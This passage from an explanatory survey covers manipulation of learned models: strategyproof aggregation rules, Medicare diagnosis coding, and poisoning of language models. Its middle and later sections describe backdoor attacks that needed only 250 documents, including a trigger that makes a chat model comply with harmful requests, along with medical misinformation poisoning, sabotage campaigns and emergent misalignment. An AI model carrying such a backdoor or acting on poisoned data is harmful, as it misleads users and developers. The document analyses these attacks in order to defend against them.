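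The method also requires that the correct answer become known later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply it to questions such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors can answer afterwards. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such checks. The method therefore offers little help with questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

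### Limiting each user's pull

Licchavi, a method from Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, needs neither payments nor correct answers. It trains a personal model for each user and a shared model for the group, and penalises differences between them. Under a squared penalty, a user's pull on the shared model grows with the distance between the two models, so exaggeration works as it does with the mean. Licchavi instead uses the penalty

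w · √(δ² + z²)

for each parameter, where z is the distance between the user's value and the shared one. The slope of this penalty is the user's pull, and it never exceeds w.

The number δ shrinks as a user supplies more data. With the settings from the paper's experiment, a user with 99 answers pulls with a force of 0.71 when their model is 1 unit away, 0.995 at 10 units, and still less than 1 at 1,000 units. A user with three answers pulls with a force of 0.20 at 1 unit, so users who give fewer answers have less influence.

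Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is strategyproof for users with enough data if each user's loss splits into a separate term for every parameter. Most models don't meet this condition, because the best value of one parameter depends on the others. Linked coordinates cause the same problem in Border and Jordan's voting theorem. Without the condition, a lie can cut the distance between the shared model and the user's ideal by an arbitrarily large factor. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a limit on this factor for large groups, but they rely on a quadratic approximation of the other users' combined loss that they do not fully justify.

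Licchavi was also tested on a small language model, fine-tuned on tweets from 100 users. Licchavi predicted the next word about as well as the version with a squared penalty, but none of the users were strategic. The limit on influence applies to each account, so someone with 50 fake accounts gets 50 times as much influence. Licchavi therefore needs data from verified users.

### How much strategic labeling anyone has measured

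The case that labelers manipulate RLHF is almost entirely theoretical. No published experiment appears to have found labelers misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues present only theorems, Sun and colleagues simulated the misreporting in their tests, and Hao and Duan generated their labelers' preferences at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied real annotators, but used their choices to compare aggregation rules, not to look for misreporting.

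Even in theory, misreporting doesn't always help the party that does it. Besides the result on pooled RLHF, *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses a model that two parties shape by repeatedly curating its data, and proves that neither can gain by lying about its preferences. An and Du's *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

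The closest field evidence comes from studies cited by Hao and Duan. In these studies, many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied in screening questions about their demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid work. This shows that paid workers will lie for money, but not that they care what a model says. A hired labeler with no stake in the model has little reason to manipulate it. Users and organised groups whose feedback is also used in training may have more reason to.

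Researchers have measured other faults in labels that look at least as serious as strategic misreporting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many responses don't express a real preference. If so, the "true weights" that a strategyproof rule is designed to elicit may not exist for some labelers and questions.

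Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who miss such a swap seem unlikely to be following a careful plan to manipulate a model. Wu also corrupted training labels and had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of them to halve the reward signal. That suggests one person lying in a large pool would have little effect overall, though false labels on one narrow topic could still distort the model there. Standard accuracy on pairs of responses hardly changed even when the signal had halved, so a developer relying on it could miss a successful manipulation.

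## High-impact uses and the assumptions that fail in them

A payment formula or a language model can affect millions of people, so a profitable false report can do far more harm there than in a company's spam filter. Whether strategyproof rules would protect such systems depends on the premises behind their guarantees. For the median, absolute loss and resistant lines, there are five:

- Each source's ideal outcome is its true value.
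- Identities are fixed, so one source can't take part as several.
- Features are public, so a source can misreport only its label.
- Each source cares only about the model's output for its own cases.
- Sources understand the rule well enough to see that lying can't help them.

Huang and colleagues' rule needs no payments, label checks or assumptions about what sources know of each other. That makes it easy to apply, but if one of its premises fails, nothing else protects the model's accuracy.

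If the first premise fails, a strategyproof rule can still be useless, as with the homeowner who wants a low valuation. Suppose five sources have measured values of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, but each wants the highest prediction it can get and can report at most 10. All five report 10, so the median is 10 regardless of the measured values.

The last premise matters less for the median than for a lottery. Some students in the Valencia experiment misreported even when they had nothing to gain. If the five sources above do want accurate predictions, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the source at 7 mistakenly reports 10. Under random dictator, the result is 10 whenever the rule draws that source.

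### False identities

A source with several accounts can move the median without reporting a false value, so checking each value against the truth would not detect the manipulation. With honest reports of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, the median is 4. If the source at 7 opens two more accounts and reports 7 from all three, the reports become 1, 2, 4, 7, 7, 7 and 9, and the median rises to 7.

The number of extra accounts needed to move the median depends more on how closely opinion is divided than on how many people take part. If 700,000 sources have the value 0 and 300,000 have the value 1, moving the median to 1 takes about 400,000 extra accounts. If the split is 500,001 to 500,000, it takes two.

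Some strategyproof rules resist false accounts. For example, the designer can fix the number 3 in advance and return it whenever it lies between the lowest and highest reports. If all the reports are above 3, the rule returns the lowest, and if all are below 3, it returns the highest. In Moulin's terms, all but two of the phantoms are at 3. Copies of an existing report change nothing, and a new extreme report either changes nothing or moves the result away from every honest source's value. But this rule hardly uses the data. If 99 sources have the value 9 and one has the value 1, it returns 3, and its total squared error is about 56 times the minimum. A designer who wants an accurate model usually has to verify identities instead.

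### Three uses

The premises fail in different combinations in health insurance payments, medical language models and general-purpose language models:

| Use | Who reports | What they can gain | Who is harmed | Premises that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare risk adjustment | Insurers | Higher payments | Taxpayers, people who pay premiums, insurers that code less | Ideal outcome, public features, own cases only |
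| Medical language models | Anyone whose text enters the training data | Sales, or wider belief in a claim | Patients | Ideal outcome, fixed identities, own cases only |
| General-purpose models trained on web text | Anyone who publishes online | Favourable answers, hidden control or damage | Users and developers | All five |

### Diagnosis coding in Medicare

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover and receive a fixed payment for each person. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the payment using a regression model that predicts a person's costs from their age, sex, other characteristics and the diagnoses that the insurers submit.

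KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, shows how one more diagnosis can raise an insurer's payment. In its example, a 73-year-old man has diabetes and heart failure, and his insurer receives $12,000 a year for a member of average risk. The model adds up the weights for his characteristics to give a risk score of 1.034. CMS divides this by 1.067 to keep the average score at 1, then subtracts 5.9% because Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. His final score is 0.912, so the insurer receives $10,943. If the insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his final score rises to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911.

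The extra diagnosis in this example is genuine. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists more complete documentation as one cause of high scores and fraudulent data as another. It adds that the available data often don't allow anyone to separate the causes. Its figures therefore measure the effect of heavier coding, not the amount of lying:

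- Medicare will spend about $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare.
- Coding accounts for $22 billion of this. Most of the rest arises because the plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict.
- Scores are about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and about 4% higher after the 5.9% reduction.
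- The extra spending raises premiums for everyone in Medicare's Part B, which covers doctors' services, by about $175 a year each. That includes people who have stayed in traditional Medicare.

The first premise fails here because an insurer gains from any increase in the predicted cost, whether or not the prediction becomes more accurate. The third fails because diagnoses are features, and the insurer supplies them. Each insurer also has many members, so it cares about total payments, not the accuracy of one prediction. Insurers do understand the rule, because CMS publishes the weights, but this makes it easier for them to see which diagnoses increase their payments.

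The 5.9% reduction doesn't remove the incentive, because it applies to every insurer regardless of how it codes. An insurer that coded the man in KFF's example as traditional Medicare does would receive $11,629 without the reduction, so it loses $686 and can recover the money only by finding more diagnoses. According to MedPAC, 16% of members in 2024 were in plans whose extra coding was below the reduction, while eight organisations had average coding intensity more than 20% above the traditional level. CMS nevertheless considers the uniform reduction sufficient for 2027, although MedPAC's estimate of a remaining 4% suggests it isn't.

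KFF also discusses an analysis by CMS staff, which estimated that the remaining excess would have been only 1.5–2% if the current model had been used in 2022. Because coding grows more intensive over time, KFF considers this estimate consistent with 4% in 2026.

### Which Medicare models learn from insurers' reports

CMS trains its main Medicare Advantage payment model on data from traditional Medicare, not on the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers submit. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the 2027 version was fitted to diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. CMS uses insurers' diagnoses only later, when it calculates payments with the finished model. The best-known case of strategic reporting in US health care is therefore mostly strategic classification, in which people change the inputs to a model that already exists.

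By contrast, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), the model for prescription drug cover (Part D) is trained on 2024 drug costs and 2023 diagnoses, and the diagnoses come from both Original Medicare claims and Medicare Advantage insurers' records. False diagnoses can therefore enter its training data.

They can also enter the data for the model used in the Affordable Care Act's insurance markets. CMS's *2026 benefit year final HHS risk adjustment model coefficients* (2025) shows that the 2026 version was fitted to individual records from 2020 to 2022. The actuarial firm Wakely's *Final 2027 HHS HCC Risk Adjustment Model Impact Estimates* (2026) reports that the next version uses records from 2021 to 2023. Insurers submit these records themselves, and CMS guidance (2025) requires the data to be sufficient in quantity and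 quality.

Who pays for inflated diagnoses depends on whether they are in the training data. Suppose a condition adds $3,000 to a person's annual costs, and insurers A and B each have 1,000 members with it. A reports its 1,000 cases, but B reports 1,500, including 500 people whose costs are no higher than normal.

| Data used to train the model | Extra payment per diagnosis | Paid to A | Paid to B |
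|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate outside data | $3,000 | $3.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Both insurers' data, pooled | $2,400 | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Each insurer's own data, separately | $3,000 for A, $2,000 for B | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

Each insurer's members actually cost an extra $3 million. If the model is fitted to outside data, the government overpays B by $1.5 million. If it is fitted to both insurers' pooled data, B's false cases make the condition look cheaper, so total payments are correct but B gains $0.6 million at A's expense. Fitting a separate model for each insurer removes B's gain in this example. For 2027, CMS is moving toward this by fitting the drug model separately for Medicare Advantage plans and stand-alone drug plans. It acknowledges that the two types of plan differ partly because stand-alone plans can't influence which diagnoses get recorded. Within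 each group, though, an insurer that codes heavily can still gain at the expense of one that doesn't.

In January 2025, CMS (2025) reported that it was working on a version of the main model trained on Medicare Advantage insurers' own data and could start introducing it as early as 2027. It has not done so for 2027. The change could reduce the government's overpayment, but the pooled example suggests it would also make honest insurers pay for the others' inflated coding.

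Original Medicare isn't a perfectly neutral source either. CMS found that diagnosis coding in Original Medicare also became more intensive between 2019 and 2024, partly because health care providers responded to changing incentives. It calls this the main reason an updated model, proposed for 2027 and then postponed, differs from the current one. The updated model would have lowered the weights for lung and kidney conditions by 14.3% each.

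### Linking diagnoses to treatment

From 2027, CMS will generally ignore diagnoses that an insurer adds from a review of medical records without linking them to a particular visit or service. The exception is members who switch between Medicare Advantage organisations. CMS also left unlinked diagnoses out of the drug model's training data. This is a provenance check, which tests where data came from.

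CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53%. But it also expects the underlying trend in coding to raise average scores by 2.5% in 2027, which would more than offset the reduction within a year. The 1.53% estimate may also be too high. Fiedler (2026), a Brookings Institution economist, points out that unlinked reviews raised average scores by about 1.8% in 2021. Unless their contribution has since grown a lot, CMS seems to assume that insurers will recover few of the excluded diagnoses by other means. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses added through record reviews in 2022, and insurers may now put more effort into linking reviews.

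Linking a diagnosis to a service record shows that a visit took place, but not that the diagnosis was correct or affected the patient's treatment. The link still makes a diagnosis harder to invent, because the insurer needs a matching record that an auditor could check.

### Medical language models

A medical language model may learn from text written by people its developer doesn't know. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated what a dishonest contributor could do. They replaced some of the text in The Pile, a public collection often used for training, with medical misinformation about selected concepts and kept other concepts as controls. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

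The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, a 2024 preprint, reports the same pattern when the false data enter during fine-tuning, when developers later adapt a model to a task. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores could easily miss the corruption.

Misinformation that makes up one token in 100,000 of a dataset can be a large share of the text on a particular topic, and the share within the topic matters more. If accurate text about a drug makes up 0.01% of the tokens, misinformation amounting to 0.001% is about a tenth as much. If accurate text makes up only 0.001%, half of the text about the drug is false. The study's supplementary figures show that specific drug names are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among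 the most common. A source has the most influence where few others have supplied data, as with rare search queries.

Strategyproofness would help little in medicine even if developers could achieve it. A company that promotes a useless supplement wants the model to recommend it to other people, whatever the company believes, so its ideal outcome isn't its true belief. A false article by someone who sincerely believes that a vaccine is dangerous is an honest report. Medicine therefore needs an outside standard of truth, which the learning game doesn't include.

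Alber and colleagues used such a standard to check models' answers. They compared medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, and caught 91.9% of harmful content. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 85.7%, so about one warning in five was a false alarm. Because the method checks a model's answers, it doesn't depend on finding the bad training data. But it is only as complete as the database, which may have little on new drugs or disputed treatments.

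### A few hundred documents in a web-scale dataset

General-purpose models train on far more text, which might make each contributor harmless if influence fell in proportion to 1/n, as it does for the mean. An attacker would then need more documents as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was responding with gibberish.

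The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another test, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. As in the earlier tests, the success of both attacks depended much more on the number of malicious examples than on their share of the data.

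The result is easier to understand if we treat the backdoor as a separate case for the model to learn. In the earlier example of a line fitted to 998 sources at x = 0 and two at x = 1, each of the two had half the weight at x = 1, regardless of how many sources were at x = 0. Likewise, ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they offer little evidence against the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

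This also means that 250 documents may not be enough to change what a model says about aspirin, because a false claim has to compete with a great deal of accurate text. Alber and colleagues studied false claims of this kind and measured the attack as a share of the data. A share of 0.001% of the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contained. The two studies used different models and data, so this comparison is rough.

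Souly and colleagues also found that the language-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable when they continued training on clean text alone. The rate depended on how the malicious examples had been mixed in. The largest model they trained from scratch is small by current standards, so their experiments can't show whether the number of malicious examples an attack needs stays constant for much larger models. But the results undermine the argument that a small contributor is harmless if the dataset is big enough.

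All five premises fail for web text. A publisher can create many sites, chooses the whole text and not just a label, and may want to influence the model's answers to other people. Most publishers don't know which pages a developer will use or how it will use them, and some don't want the model to work.

### People who want a favourable model and people who want a broken one

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty data to the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data are code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An insider told *The Register* that the project's members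 work for major US AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many sites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the data, so the campaign is good evidence that some people want to sabotage models, but not that they have succeeded.

*治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), a commentary on "AI pollution" in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, describes a hidden commercial trade in "AI poisoning". Its operators mass-produce false web pages and news items so that AI systems absorb them and give the desired answer to particular questions. A shopper may then get a recommendation for a heavily promoted product, or a patient may get advice based on an invented medical case. Some of this content may reach chatbots through live web searches instead of training, much as insurers' diagnoses reach Medicare's main model only after it is finished.

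China's internet regulator has made AI data poisoning a main target of a campaign against abuses of AI. A commentary on the campaign calls for clearer legal responsibility, penalties, and data that developers can trace and verify. It gives no figures for cases or penalties, so it is evidence of the authorities' intentions but not of the campaign's results.

A merchant wants the model to recommend its product, but it also wants people to keep trusting the model, so it has a reason not to ruin it. Rival merchants push the model toward different products, which may cancel part of the effect. A merchant should stop if a fine or the risk of exposure outweighs the gain from extra sales. A saboteur, by contrast, gains from every error, and other saboteurs' work adds to the damage. Someone who believes that AI threatens humanity may also accept considerable personal risk.

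Incentives can therefore deter merchants, at least in principle, but a median-type rule alone doesn't provide the right ones. Under such a rule, a merchant would state its preferred answer without exaggeration, and that answer would still be an advertisement. Against saboteurs, the designer needs methods that limit the damage whatever the source wants.

### Where medians also resist saboteurs

Robust statistics studies estimates that remain useful when part of the data is arbitrarily wrong. It measures how far bad data can move the result, regardless of why anyone supplied them. For example, suppose 100 honest sources have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten saboteurs each report 1,000. The mean rises from 0.5 to about 91, but the median rises only to about 0.55. Saboteurs can't move the median outside the range of the honest reports as long as they supply fewer than half of all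 reports.

Much of this advantage disappears if the designer limits reports to values between 0 and 1. The ten saboteurs can then report at most 1, so the mean also rises only to about 0.55. On a closely divided question, the median can be more fragile than the mean. If 51 sources have the value 1 and 50 have the value 0, adding two false reports of 0 changes the median from 1 to 0, but the mean only from 0.505 to 0.495.

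A strategyproof regression rule may give a saboteur a great deal of power. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, one source is at x = 10 and eleven are at x = 1, where their true value is 0. Suppose the distant source is a saboteur and reports 1,000. Ordinary absolute loss still gives a slope of 0, because the eleven others outweigh it. The leverage-weighted rule of Huang and colleagues gets the best possible accuracy guarantee for honest data from its weights, but here those weights let the saboteur determine the model. The distant source has ten times the weight of any other, so the slope and the prediction for each of the eleven both become 100.

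Ordinary absolute loss has a similar weakness if saboteurs can choose their features. At x = 20, the same source would outweigh the eleven others under that rule too. Under a lottery such as random dictator, one saboteur among 100 sources has a 1% chance of determining the whole model. A rule therefore needs separate checks for strategyproofness and robustness, even though the median offers some of both.

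A robust method can also remove data the designer needs. Suppose 95 of 100 patients cost $2,000 each and five cost $100,000 each. The median cost is $2,000, but an insurer needs an average of $6,900 per patient to cover the bills. A Medicare model that minimised absolute loss would tend to underpay for conditions that are occasionally very expensive.

CMS faced this problem in practice with skin substitutes, which are products for treating wounds. About 56,000 people in Original Medicare had extremely high spending on them in 2024. The proposed 2027 model weighted skin conditions 42.9% more heavily than the current model. The spending was real, so it would have been wrong to discard it as an error. But the government was about to cut the prices sharply, so CMS also fitted the model with prices reduced by 90%, and the increase shrank to 9.5%. Knowing why the values were extreme was more useful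 here than a general method for ignoring them.

### Limits per identity and checks on origin

A limit on each identity's influence, like the one in Licchavi, works against both merchants and saboteurs. A source can still gain influence by opening more accounts, so the protection depends on how much a new account costs. Suppose again that a company has $10 million at stake and can gain up to $1,000 from each report in a pool of 10,000. A $50 identity check for each account won't stop it from opening more, but one that costs over $1,000 would.

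For web text, the limit has to be a fixed amount, not a share of the data. If a developer accepted up to 0.001% of a 260-billion-token dataset from any one website, each site could supply 2.6 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A limit of ten documents per site would be much stricter, but an attacker could still spread 250 documents across 25 sites. It would also exclude most of the content of large, reliable sites unless the developer made exceptions for those it had checked.

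Medicare could apply a similar idea to insurers, whose identities are already known. KFF describes proposals to replace the uniform 5.9% reduction with larger reductions for insurers that have coded more heavily in the past. An insurer that inflated its scores this year would face a larger reduction later. But an insurer whose members really were sicker might also lose money, unless the calculation could separate illness from coding.

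Developers can also screen the content of training data, but the data may not resemble the harm it causes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. A screen only for dangerous advice could miss such code.

Developers can check where data came from even when they can't recognise harmful content. They can prioritise text from known publishers, record which source supplied each document, and remove a source's contributions if it later proves dishonest. *Follow the Gradient* studies how to trace harm back to training data by testing whether the parameter changes caused by training on insecure code resemble those associated with the model's later harmful answers. If such tracing became reliable, developers could hold known sources responsible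 for damage that screening missed.

Provenance checks can also fail when a trusted site is hacked or wrong, and strict rules would exclude many honest people who publish under no established name. The checks are most practical where trusted records already exist, as with medical journals or Medicare's records of visits. For the open web, a developer has to combine them with limits on each source and tests of the finished model, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger may still get past all three.
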